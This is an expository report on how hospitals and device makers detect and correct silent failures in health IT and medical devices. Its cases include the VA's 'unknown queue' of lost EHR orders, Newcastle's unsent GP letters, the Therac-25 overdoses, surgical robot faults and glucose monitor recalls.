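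The interviews do not show how long the errors lasted or how many patients each one affected, but they suggest that a weakness can recur where hospitals use the same product. In the 2013 study, one system, Cerner Millennium, scheduled the first dose of a daily drug for 8:00 the next morning unless the doctor changed the time, which could delay an antibiotic ordered in the afternoon. The hospitals in the interview study also used Cerner Millennium and had added an alert to deal with late antibiotic doses.

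### Why the figures cannot settle the comparison

Staff noticed 13.4% of system-related errors and 21.9% of clinically important prescribing errors in the 2015 study, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first covers errors of every severity and the second only those likely to cause harm. Among the potentially serious system-related errors, staff noticed 3 of 11 (27%), slightly more than 21.9%. With only 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 57%, so system errors could be either harder or easier to notice.

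The groups also overlap, because an audit of prescribing errors can include errors that the software made more likely, and nearly all the system-related errors in the 2013 study involved a doctor's action. Neither figure measures how often failures such as a reminder that has stopped appearing are detected, because an auditor looking for wrong prescriptions will usually miss such failures.

*Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital*, a study by researchers at Helsinki University Hospital, links 92 severe medication errors, 43% of all the severe ones, to a new record system. The researchers attributed 55% of the 92 to how staff used the system, 24% to technical faults and 21% to both. They started from incident reports, so the figures cover only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

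An auditor searches every chart in the sample and so finds errors that nobody had noticed. A collection of case studies of software malfunctions includes only those that someone has already discovered, so its detection rate is always 100%.

Even with perfect records, the answer would depend on whether researchers counted errors or affected patients. If a hospital's clinicians made 1,000 serious errors in a year, each affecting one patient, and staff noticed 250 of them, staff would have noticed 25% of the clinicians' errors. If the hospital's software developed ten faults and staff noticed eight, they would have noticed 80% of the software's. But if those eight faults affected 50 patients each and the two missed faults affected 1,200 each, the noticed faults would account for only 400 of the 2,800 affected patients, or 14%.

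To compare clinician errors and system errors fairly, researchers would have to study one hospital over one period and search for both kinds with equal care. They would count the affected patients and record when each error began and when someone recognised it.

### Which kind is easier to notice and correct

People may notice clinicians' errors sooner than system errors, in part because colleagues check one another's work. A pharmacist and a nurse may each read a doctor's order before the patient receives the drug, and either may know something the doctor forgot. They are less likely to notice a missing alert if they rely on the same software as the doctor. But these checks have gaps. At the hospitals in the 2013 study, pharmacists visited the wards only during weekday business hours, and nurses could give a drug before any pharmacist had seen the order.

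Repetition makes a system error more harmful, but it also gives people more chances to discover it. Suppose a hospital's software misses four methotrexate reminders a day, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of leading someone to recognise the failure. On average, discovery would take 500 missed reminders, or 125 days. The chance that nobody would recognise the failure within a year, after 1,460 missed reminders, is 0.998^1460, or about 5%. The software fault is therefore more likely to be discovered eventually than a one-off prescribing error that staff have a one in four chance of ever noticing, although hundreds of patients may go without their reminder first.

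That calculation assumes each missed reminder gives a separate chance of discovery. If all the doctors trust the software equally, the chance may be close to zero every time. Someone also has to connect the individual cases and report them to the software team.

Staff can test software whenever they like. For example, they can create a fictional patient who has taken amiodarone for two years without a thyroid test, open the record and check whether the reminder appears. The Brigham failure came to light in essentially this way, during a demonstration held for another purpose. Hospitals have no equivalent test for whether a tired doctor will overlook an allergy on a given night. Yet few of the surveyed officers had discovered malfunctions through testing, so many hospitals may be making little use of it.

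Software can also keep a record of every alert and every change to a rule, whereas a clinician's reasoning may leave no trace. But these logs can fail too. When Wright and colleagues investigated the lead-test reminder, they found that the automatic log of rule changes did not work properly, so they had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained.

Software's clearest advantage seems to be that its errors are easier to correct. A single change to the amiodarone rule restored the reminder for every patient. Correcting clinicians' errors usually means changing the habits of many people, and hospitals often don't try. Of the 48 captured harm events in the US inspector general's sample with enough information about follow-up, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Training also has to be repeated, and one interviewee told Kinlay and colleagues that system-related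 errors sometimes increase again when new staff arrive.

But a hospital cannot always make the change it wants. Some interviewees said that certain errors would remain because the system's design could not be altered, and others expected changes to introduce new errors. A harmful change also reaches every user as quickly as a fix does. The upgrade that caused 859,182 surplus alerts at Brigham included a minor cleanup that programmers did not expect to affect the reminders. The resulting errors included a mammogram recommendation for a healthy two-month-old boy.

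A system whose errors are harder to notice may still leave fewer unnoticed errors overall if it prevents enough other errors. At the two Sydney hospitals in the 2013 study, prescribing errors fell from 406 to 185 per 100 admissions after electronic prescribing replaced paper, even though the new systems introduced 78 errors of their own. If staff had caught half of the errors on paper and none after the change, the number of unnoticed errors would still have fallen, from 203 to 185 per 100 admissions. This comparison weights every error equally, so it doesn't show whether the remaining unnoticed errors were more or less dangerous than the old ones.

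## Making lost orders and results visible

When an order is lost, the doctor who signed it assumes a colleague is dealing with it, and the department that should have received it doesn't know it exists. A pharmacist could question a wrong prescription, but a lost order gives staff nothing to check. Laboratory results can also be sent and reach nobody. Neither the sender nor the intended recipient has a reason to look for the missing item, so the software has to show them that it is missing.

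### The unknown queue

On 24 October 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA hospital to use a new EHR from Cerner, which also supplied the Sydney hospitals in the interview study. *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes what happened to orders the software could not deliver.

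A doctor ordering a follow-up appointment, for example, had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The software had data matching each type of order to the locations able to carry it out, but the list showed every location at the hospital. If the doctor picked one that did not match, the software accepted the signature, showed the order as successfully entered, and sent it to a holding list called the unknown queue. The clinic received nothing, the doctor got no warning, and hospital staff could not open the queue themselves. The hospital's previous record system would have warned the doctor and refused the signature.

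Patients gave the first clue when they asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. On 28 October, four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. Staff had created these orders by retyping radiology orders from the old system into the new one.

Detecting the problem therefore took less than a week, but correcting it took far longer. Between October 2020 and June 2021, the software failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 were for other services, such as heart tracings, referrals and follow-up appointments. Doctors who knew about the queue still got no warning when a particular order went into it. To clear the queue, a Cerner employee had to send hospital staff a daily list, and the staff cancelled and re-entered every order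 on it.

Donald Remy, then the department's deputy secretary, disputed the total. He argued that clinicians had mistakenly created the radiology orders for walk-in patients, so they should not count as unfilled. VA OIG kept them in the total because radiology staff had to deal with each one. Remy accepted that the other 2,512 orders had gone unfilled.

### How VA graded the harm

VA clinicians began reviewing the queued orders in June 2021. They assessed 1,286 orders, written by 273 clinicians, and identified 149 events that had harmed patients.

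| Grade | VA's definition | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Permanent loss of some bodily function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 | A homeless patient at risk of suicide missed a psychiatric follow-up due at four weeks. Two weeks later he called a crisis line, and a hospital admitted him |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 | A patient with swollen legs never got compression stockings and later needed urgent care |
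| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for education and treatment |

The grades measure a delay's consequences rather than its length, so a 14-month wait can count as minor. They can also be assigned too early, because some effects of delayed care appear only after a review has finished. VA's figures date from February 2022, apart from one major case added later. In April 2022, a doctor diagnosed diabetic kidney disease in the patient with diabetes, though VA OIG did not attribute the disease to the missed appointment.

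The 149 events may involve fewer than 149 patients, because some patients had several orders in the queue and one had 29. The full number of harmful events could be higher than 149, because the reviewers assessed far fewer orders than the queue had received. VA OIG did not independently check the department's data.

VA rated the queue's risk as major in severity, frequent and very difficult to detect. Its version of failure mode and effects analysis scores severity and frequency but not detection, so VA added a detection rating.

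### Who should have watched the queue

A Cerner leader said that every customer had the queue. Customers had discussed problems with it on a help forum since at least 2014. Cerner produced a document asserting that a VA leader had approved the queue's use in January 2020, but that leader and their supervisor told VA OIG that they had not known about the queue before the launch. VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner had given VA information it could act on.

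Remy, by contrast, wrote that VA and Cerner had discussed the queue at a workshop in 2020, that it was a failsafe working as designed, and that orders usually go unfilled because of human error, such as a typing mistake. He blamed both sides for a six-week period in which staff did not work through the backlog and Cerner did not remind them to. VA OIG agreed that the queue worked as designed but rejected the emphasis on human error, because the software had offered doctors the wrong locations and then accepted them.

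Remy was right that holding an undeliverable order is safer than discarding it. Once VA hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest knew how to use the queue that held these orders, they opposed removing it. But the queue protects patients only if somebody checks it, and nobody at the Spokane hospital could do that without the vendor's help.

Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the list in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, 16 months after the first report. From March 2022, hospital staff could produce the list of queued orders themselves. Yet on 16 May 2022, VA OIG found 206 orders still in the queue. Hospital leaders said they were following the agreed routine for clearing it, but that the routine could leave orders in the queue.

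On 23 June, the head of VA's EHR programme told VA OIG that the work was complete and that the queue held an average of 28 orders. That morning, VA OIG had counted 522 at six hospitals. Remy's letter suggests a partial explanation: 28 was the average at Spokane alone in May, and only five orders were waiting there on the day of the meeting. If so, nearly all of the 522 were at hospitals that had adopted the system later. Neither figure shows how long the orders had waited, which matters more to patients than how many there were.

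VA OIG had recommended that the department review why Cerner failed to inform it of the queue, and closed that recommendation in September 2022 as not implemented. In February 2023 it closed as implemented a second recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the process for managing it. Two months later VA paused most further launches of the EHR, which now belongs to Oracle. Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reported that VA planned to resume launches in April 2026 at four sites in Michigan and to reach 13 sites that year.

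The closed recommendations do not show how many orders are waiting now. In August 2025, VA OIG (2025) still cited the queue as a case of the new system harming patients. A year later, with launches under way again, Baumgartner (2026), a congressman from Washington state, pressed the department about open recommendations from other audits, including those on performance incidents and the programme's schedule. Each new hospital still has to learn to manage the queue. VA staff concluded in 2021 that new sites would need to monitor it from their first day for at least a year.

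### The unsent letters at Newcastle

Letters can also go unsent. In September 2023, Newcastle Hospitals, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in northern England, identified 24,000 documents from the previous five years that it might not have sent to patients' general practitioners (GPs). They included discharge summaries, which tell a GP what happened in hospital and what to do next.

When one member of staff at Newcastle Hospitals drafted a letter, a second clinician had to approve it. According to Computing's *24,000 letters to patients lost by NHS hospital*, the second clinician first had to change their status in the software to "signing clinician". Otherwise the letter stayed in a document folder that, according to the BBC's *Newcastle Hospitals says computer error lost patient letters*, few staff knew existed.

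According to Pulse, staff eventually told the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals in England, that delayed letters were putting patients at risk. The trust found the documents after the regulator wrote to it. UKAuthority's *Five years of missed EHR issue at Newcastle hospital* reports that most consultants had unsent letters in their accounts. The 24,000 figure is an upper limit on missing letters because it includes internal documents and perhaps duplicates and letters created in error.

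GPs sometimes notice when letters are missing. Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust's *IT glitch fixed* describes a fault that, over several years, kept electronic letters about some 53,000 patients from reaching GPs, although many of the letters also went by post. The fault came to light when one surgery realised it was missing information.

But a surgery usually doesn't know which letters to expect. In *Clinical correspondence failures between point of care*, a presentation to the NHS board for Newcastle's region, Smith and Evans estimated that GPs there receive 15 million letters, results and other items a year, about five per patient, and that 0.1% of transfers fail. They extrapolated from a single surgery, so the estimate is very rough. At those rates, a surgery with 10,000 patients would receive about 960 items a week and miss about one.

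### Confirming receipt

Smith and Evans recommend "closed loop" transfer, in which the receiving system returns a confirmation and the sender can see whether that confirmation has arrived. They compare this to the two blue ticks in WhatsApp.

An order confirmation is useful only if it comes from the department that will do the work. At Spokane, doctors got a confirmation from the system they were typing into, which meant only that this system had accepted the order. Even a confirmation from the department may show only that a computer received the order, not that a person has read it. For a test result that needs urgent treatment, the software should not confirm delivery until a clinician acknowledges the result.

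Data can also be wrong even when its delivery is confirmed. *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (2024) describes a fault in the data that VA hospitals on the new EHR sent to a shared database. Hospitals on the old system used this database to check for drug interactions and allergies. A coding error attached the wrong drug identifier to some prescriptions filled by post. VA and its vendor had tested whether data reached the database, but nobody had verified that it was accurate when staff at hospitals on the old system used it.

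The wrong identifiers dated from as early as October 2020. Staff at an older hospital noticed an incorrect drug check on 31 March 2023, and the vendor corrected the software a week later. The investigation then revealed other errors, such as missing prescriptions and allergy warnings. VA could not tell which patients these errors had affected, so it considered about 250,000 people to be at risk. The records with wrong identifiers did arrive, so confirmations of receipt would not have exposed the problem. To catch it, staff would have to compare a sample of received records with the originals.

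### Time limits and named owners

A sender may not notice that a confirmation is missing, so the software needs a time limit, after which it tells the sender that the order has not arrived. For the Spokane patient at risk of suicide, the limit should have applied to booking the appointment, not to the appointment itself. A warning two days after the order would have left almost four weeks to arrange the visit, whereas a warning after the missed visit would have left only two weeks before the crisis. The sender's system should track the time limit, because a receiving system that has broken down cannot send the warning.

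The right time limit depends on the order. An hour may be too long for an emergency blood test and far too short for a routine referral. If the limit is too short, doctors may miss real warnings among the false ones. Suppose a hospital sends 1,200 orders a day, of which 12 get lost and 60 arrive after the limit. Doctors would receive 72 warnings, five out of six of them unnecessary. Each warning also needs a second recipient in case the doctor who placed the order is on leave or has left the hospital.

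Every error queue needs a named owner who checks it and can correct what is in it. After Spokane, VA hospitals in the region appointed one person and two deputies for each site. Owners also need to know that their queues exist, so before launch a hospital should ask its vendor for a list of every place where an order, result or letter can stop. In Newcastle, the unsent letters were in a folder in individual consultants' accounts, but few staff knew the folder was there. Owners should regularly receive a message giving the number of items in the queue and the age of the oldest.

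Spokane staff spent an estimated 165 hours working on the queue between November 2021 and early May 2022, or about six hours a week. A hospital leader told VA OIG that the constant vigilance was burning staff out. It is better to stop items from entering the queue, as the old record system did by refusing the doctor's signature.

### Reconciling orders sent and received

Reconciliation means comparing a list of what one system sent with a list of what another received. Suppose a hospital's doctors send 1,200 orders on Monday and its departments record 1,188:

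1,200 sent − 1,188 received = 12 to trace

An analyst matches the order numbers on the two lists to identify the 12 unmatched orders. Five were sent just before midnight and appear on Tuesday's list. Doctors cancelled three before they arrived. The remaining four are in an error queue because their location did not match the location list. Staff re-enter them the same morning, check whether any patient was harmed, and correct the location list so that the next order gets through.

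Comparing only totals can undercount missing orders. If three of the 1,188 received orders were duplicates, only 1,185 different orders arrived and 15 are missing, not 12. The received list also has to come from the departments. At Spokane, a list of orders that the EHR had accepted would have included those in the unknown queue, so the totals would have agreed.

Reconciliation can also miss work that nobody sent. At Newcastle, comparing letters sent with letters received would have shown no gap, because the missing letters never left the hospital. To find them, the trust would have had to compare letters drafted with letters sent. It would have had to check a list of patients' visits to catch letters that nobody had drafted.

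A daily comparison is too slow for urgent orders, but it would limit many failures to a day. BHRUT's *Notification of Internal incident regarding ED discharge summaries* describes a faulty cable that stopped a London trust's emergency department from sending discharge summaries to GPs. Any comparison of the summaries at the sending and receiving ends would have shown that summaries were missing. The trust replaced the cable, set up alerts for its IT staff and arranged to send the missing summaries again.

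### Showing that a service is unavailable

Some decision support depends on a separate service that receives patient data and returns advice. If the service fails, the advice may disappear, as the imaging advice described earlier did for four days.

Thayer, Miller and colleagues studied such an arrangement at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in *Assessing the Safety of Custom Web-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019). The hospital had built Care Assistant, software that looks like part of the EHR but uses outside web services for tasks such as working out which vaccines a child needs. The researchers, several of whom had helped develop the software, reviewed incident reports and code changes from 2008 to 2016 and interviewed staff. They found five malfunctions among 20 decision support tools.

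Two of the malfunctions were serious. In one, an update slowed the vaccine service so much that it became overloaded at a busy time of day. Because the service had not failed completely, doctors' computers kept waiting for a response, and when a doctor tried to close the patient's record, the whole EHR froze. The outage lasted two hours. In the other, staff released a change too early and directed the EHR to servers that were not ready, which disabled nearly all the tools for three hours. A third malfunction caused error messages and crashes, and the hospital withdrew a feature for signing off visits. The feature was unavailable for 52 days while programmers repaired the software.

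Most of these failures were obvious to users, but the hospital recorded a major incident only after at least five users reported it, so the study could easily have missed silent ones.

A better design would stop waiting for the service after a few seconds and show the doctor a notice such as "Vaccine advice unavailable: check the schedule by hand". The record would stay usable, and the doctor would not mistake the missing advice for an all-clear.

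Such a notice appears only if the software detects the failure. The drug classification service in the 2018 collection of malfunctions returned "false" for every query, so a check for missing answers would have missed the fault. Staff may also stop reading notices that appear too often. VA OIG found that the new EHR had hundreds of major performance incidents at its first five hospitals, and a notice for each would soon have become routine.

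### Sending test patients through the live system

A hospital can use a fictional patient to test the whole route from order to result. Each morning, a program might order a blood test for this patient, check that the order appears on the laboratory's list, return an invented result and check that it reaches the doctor's inbox. If any step fails, the program alerts the software team before most of the day's patients arrive. The hospital has to label the fictional patient clearly so that nobody looks for them on a ward, sends them a bill or includes them in statistics.

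An order for a test patient tests only the route that order takes. At Spokane, a daily test order to a correctly matched clinic would have arrived every time while orders to other locations disappeared. Suppose a hospital has 50 types of order and 40 locations, and 5% of the 2,000 combinations lead to an error queue. If staff test 20 combinations at random, the chance that all 20 orders arrive is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Using a program to test all 2,000 before launch, and again whenever the list of combinations changes, is safer.

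Testers also tend to skip actions that are common in real work. In Philadelphia, a change to Care Assistant stopped users from locking a workstation before leaving it. Clinicians lock their screens all the time, but testers rarely do, so the fault went unnoticed in the test system for 34 days. A developer found it while testing something else, before it reached the live system.

Thayer and colleagues say that hospitals rarely, if ever, allow tests of individual software components in a live EHR, for security and safety reasons. They suggest recording real activity and replaying it in a copy of the system, so that tests would include the actions that testers forget. A copy may still lack working connections to outside organisations. Nextgov's *Change Healthcare attack delayed EHR testing at Chicago site, VA watchdog says* (2025) reports that a ransomware attack on an outside company in February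 2024 disrupted tests of such connections at a federal hospital in North Chicago, which began using the same EHR as Spokane at around that time.

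## Making medical devices and surgical robots report their own faults

Staff may have hours or days to find a lost order, but a machine that acts directly on the body can injure a patient in less than a second. Such a machine relies on sensors and software to track its own state, such as the position of a moving part or the dose delivered so far. If that information is wrong, the machine can harm a patient while its display looks normal. Staff can recognise the fault only if something independent of the display contradicts it, such as a second sensor or the patient's cry of pain.

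### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died from complications of the overdose, although one also had terminal cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

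The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired electrons at a target to produce X-rays. This took about 100 times the beam current, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror that staff used with a light to aim the beam. This position had no dose sensor, since nobody expected the beam to be on. The main hazard was that the stronger electron beam used for X-rays could reach a patient without the target and filter in the way.

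An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are circuits or mechanical parts that block the beam when the equipment is wrongly set, whatever the software does. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of four in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode.

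Investigators traced three of the six overdoses to two programming errors. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected the entry. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the program did not register changes to the prescription. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The program never checked that the two matched, and the screen showed the corrected entry and the words "beam ready". Three weeks later, the same error gave another patient in Tyler a fatal overdose.

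A counter overflow caused the radiation overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program ran one test several hundred times, adding one to the counter on each pass, and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, while the turntable was still in the aiming position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, instead of 86.

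Ordinary testing could easily have missed this error. If a tester had given the command at 20 random moments, the chance of seeing nothing wrong would have been (255/256)^20, or about 92%.

The display did not show how large the overdoses were. At Tyler, the beam was too intense for the dose sensors, which reached their limit and gave a low reading. The screen showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, and the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant the dose was too high or too low. The operator pressed a key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when 180 had been prescribed. In Hamilton, Ontario, the year before, the display had read "no dose" and the operator had repeated the treatment four times.

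During these failures the machine stopped and displayed a message, so they were not completely silent. But operators had seen so many harmless stops that they no longer treated them as warnings. A therapist at another clinic said that about 40 dose-rate malfunctions occurred on some days.

### Ten months of doubt

AECL took about ten months from the first overdose to accept that its software could cause one. In June 1985, after a patient was burned in Marietta, Georgia, the clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. The company's engineers called back three days later and said it could not.

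After the Hamilton overdose in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that its repair had reduced the hazard at least 100,000-fold. That claim helped convince staff in Yakima that their machine had not caused a patient's burns that December. When they asked AECL anyway, it replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury.

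AECL's engineers could not reproduce the first Tyler accident either, and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found none and returned the machine to use on 7 April 1986, four days before the second accident. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault appeared only if they edited the prescription quickly. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

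If the Marietta overdose had the same cause, detection took 312 days. There is too little evidence from the first three accidents to establish whether the cause was the same. Patients reported burns throughout that time, but each hospital knew only of its own case, and AECL told Yakima and Tyler that there had been no others.

### Robots that stop and robots that carry on

Surgical robots check themselves for many faults during an operation. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period.

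A report of a death does not mean that the robot caused it. In 86 death reports up to 2012, the people reporting attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, and many of the reports gave little or no information. Malfunctions were more prominent in the injury reports, appearing in 254 of 410 (62%).

The researchers also recorded whether the surgical team restarted the robot, switched to another technique or postponed the operation. Some teams did more than one of these, and some reports described more than one fault, so the figures overlap.

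| Fault | Reports | Injuries | Restarted | Converted | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 23 | 231 | 330 | 133 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 53 | 145 | 94 |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Electrical sparks or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Unintended instrument operation | 1,078 | 52 | 31 | 93 | 21 |

A system error appears when the robot's own checks find a fault that the robot cannot correct. Staff then have to restart the robot or finish the operation without it.

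Stray current usually doesn't make a surgical robot stop. Some instruments use electricity to cut or seal tissue, and an insulating cover near the tip keeps the current away from everything else. If the cover has a hole, a spark can burn nearby tissue, possibly outside the camera's view, while the robot continues to work normally.

About 17% of the reports of sparks or damaged covers involved an injury, compared with 4% of the reports of system errors. Faults that do not stop the robot may therefore be more dangerous, but the reports probably leave out many harmless sparks, because staff are more likely to miss a spark that burns nobody than a robot that stops.

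Newer analyses are narrower. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in reports about robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 (55.7%) were hardware failures during surgery. *Robotic stapler use* (Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna, 2021) lists failure to form a staple line among the most common problems with robotic staplers, and a surgeon may have to spot that fault by looking at the tissue. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a more recent review, still uses the data to 2013 for overall figures, and those data predate many current robots.

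### The TruDi navigation system

A navigation system shows a surgeon where an instrument is inside the patient, and a wrong position on its screen may look the same as a correct one. In 2026, Reuters examined reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use in sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system.

In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. In one reported case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and in two others patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke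 patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection. It argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Acclarent also denies the allegations, which Reuters could not verify.

Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four years, or roughly nine times as many per year. The rate per operation would be unchanged if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, but the published account doesn't give the number of operations. The reports are unconfirmed and may be incomplete, and people may report more readily once a device has attracted attention.

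It is also unclear whether the AI affects the displayed position of an instrument. Acclarent described software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the doctor chooses. An instrument could appear in the wrong place for other reasons, such as a poor match between the scan and the patient's head. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need records of what the system measured and displayed during each operation.

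### Glucose monitors at home

People with diabetes may have to recognise a faulty device without help from hospital staff. A continuous glucose monitor has a sensor, worn on the arm or abdomen, that sends readings to a phone or handheld receiver. The receiver should sound an alarm if glucose is too high or too low.

In May 2025, Dexcom warned customers that the speakers in some of its glucose receivers could fail. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Glucose Receiver* (2025) attributes this to defective foam or an assembly error, which could make the speaker lose contact with the circuit board. The recall covered 602,445 G7 receivers and, according to MedTech Dive (2025), more than 700,000 receivers in all. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* lists at least 56 injuries and no deaths. A user could still look at the screen, but someone asleep would get no audible warning.

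In November 2025, Abbott recalled glucose sensors because some showed glucose as lower than it really was, so a user might eat more carbohydrate or skip insulin when glucose was already high. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* puts the number of sensors at about 3 million. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

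A device can also detect a problem but report it ambiguously. TRUE METRIX blood glucose meters display the code E-5 both for a dangerously high glucose level (above 600 mg/dL) and for a faulty test strip. A user who assumes the strip is faulty may delay urgent treatment. North Channel Star's *FDA warns risks of using TRUE METRIX blood glucose monitoring system* (2026) reports 114 serious injuries and one death. The Therac-25's Malfunction 54 was similarly ambiguous because it covered both an overdose and an underdose.

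### Second sensors and hardware interlocks

An independent second sensor could have exposed the turntable error at Yakima. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, an electrical part to measure the turntable's position separately from the computer. AECL did not announce that it would add one until February 1987, after the last overdose. The potentiometer would not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, because the turntable there was in the position the operator had asked for but the beam was wrong.

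Catching the error at Tyler required an interlock that responded to the beam itself. AECL eventually added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse that is too strong, even if the software has failed. The earlier design waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.

The Therac-20's software contained the same editing error as the Therac-25's, but its interlocks kept the error from being dangerous. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, new students made many typing mistakes, and the machine sometimes blew fuses or tripped its breakers three times a week. Its protective circuits were blocking the beam, so nobody was exposed to radiation. The school had put up with the shutdowns since buying the machine, without knowing their cause. After the Tyler accidents, its physicist, Frank Borger, traced them to the software.

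Interlocks also add to a machine's price, and Leveson and Turner report that some companies had decided interlocks were not worth the expense. A Vancouver clinic had fitted an extra interlock, which AECL described as redundant, but other users disagreed.

For glucose monitors, the second sensor is a blood glucose meter. An endocrinologist in WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026) advises patients to confirm any low reading with a finger-prick test and to compare readings with how they feel. This would catch many of the Abbott errors, but not all. If a patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL but the sensor shows 110, the patient has no low reading to confirm and may feel no symptoms. Occasional blood tests at fixed times would catch this error too, but would require more finger pricks. The patient would have to allow for normal differences between the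 two readings, because a sensor can lag up to 15 minutes behind a blood test.

A second source could also help with navigation systems. The surgeon can touch the instrument to a bony landmark visible through the endoscope and check that the screen shows the instrument there. If TruDi did display wrong positions, repeating this check before approaching an artery might have revealed the error. The check takes time, though, and a system that is accurate at one landmark may be less accurate elsewhere.

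### Self-tests and plausibility limits

Start-up tests can find a fault before a patient depends on the device. In the data from Alemzadeh and colleagues, 1,019 malfunctions were found before surgery began. The surgical team switched to another technique in only two of these cases, compared with 628 of the other 8,358 (7.5%). Some of the difference may be due to the kind of fault, since a broken instrument is easy to replace, but a team that finds a fault before the first cut also has more options. Testing each instrument's insulation beforehand would reveal holes left by earlier operations, but not holes that form during the current one.

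A start-up test would not have caught the Therac-25's programming errors, because the machine could pass every test and still fail later, when an operator typed quickly or gave a command on the 256th pass.

Devices with audible alarms need a test of the part that makes the sound. Dexcom's receivers prompt users to test the speaker each time they charge the receiver, which would reveal a speaker that had already lost contact. But FDA warns that a speaker that passes the test may still fail later. If a user charges the receiver every two days and the speaker fails at a random time, the next test will come a day later on average. The test also depends on the user listening for the beep. A receiver that measured the current through its speaker could detect a lost contact without the user's help and warn the user by phone.

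Plausibility limits flag values that make no sense, alone or in combination. A program that compared the turntable's position with the beam settings would have stopped the treatment at Tyler, because X-ray settings should not be used with the turntable in the electron position. At Hamilton, the display showed no dose after the machine had run for five seconds. With a suitable limit, the software would have flagged that reading as a possible sensor failure instead of letting the operator try again.

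Limits work less well against errors that look plausible. A glucose reading that falls from 180 to 60 mg/dL in five minutes is suspect, but a sensor that always reads 40 mg/dL too low produces a believable curve. A rule that checks only for low readings would also miss sensors that read too high, the error that led to FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* for an earlier batch of Abbott sensors. If limits are too strict, the device may reject a true reading from a very ill patient.

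### When stopping is safe

When a device detects a fault, a safe stop puts it into the least harmful state available. For a radiotherapy machine, this means turning off the beam and keeping it off. The Therac-25 often only paused, and the operator could resume treatment up to five times by pressing one key. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of retries to three. A full stop would have spared the first Tyler patient a second exposure and the Hamilton patient four more, but it would not have prevented either patient's initial exposure.

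Stopping is more dangerous when the patient depends on the device. Tandem Mobi insulin pumps suspend delivery when they detect a blockage, and some stopped when there was none. Delivery resumes only after the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery, so someone who sleeps through the alarm may go hours without insulin. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). A pump that sounded the alarm but kept trying to deliver insulin would avoid this harm. But if the blockage were real, insulin could build up in the tube and enter the body all at once when the blockage cleared.

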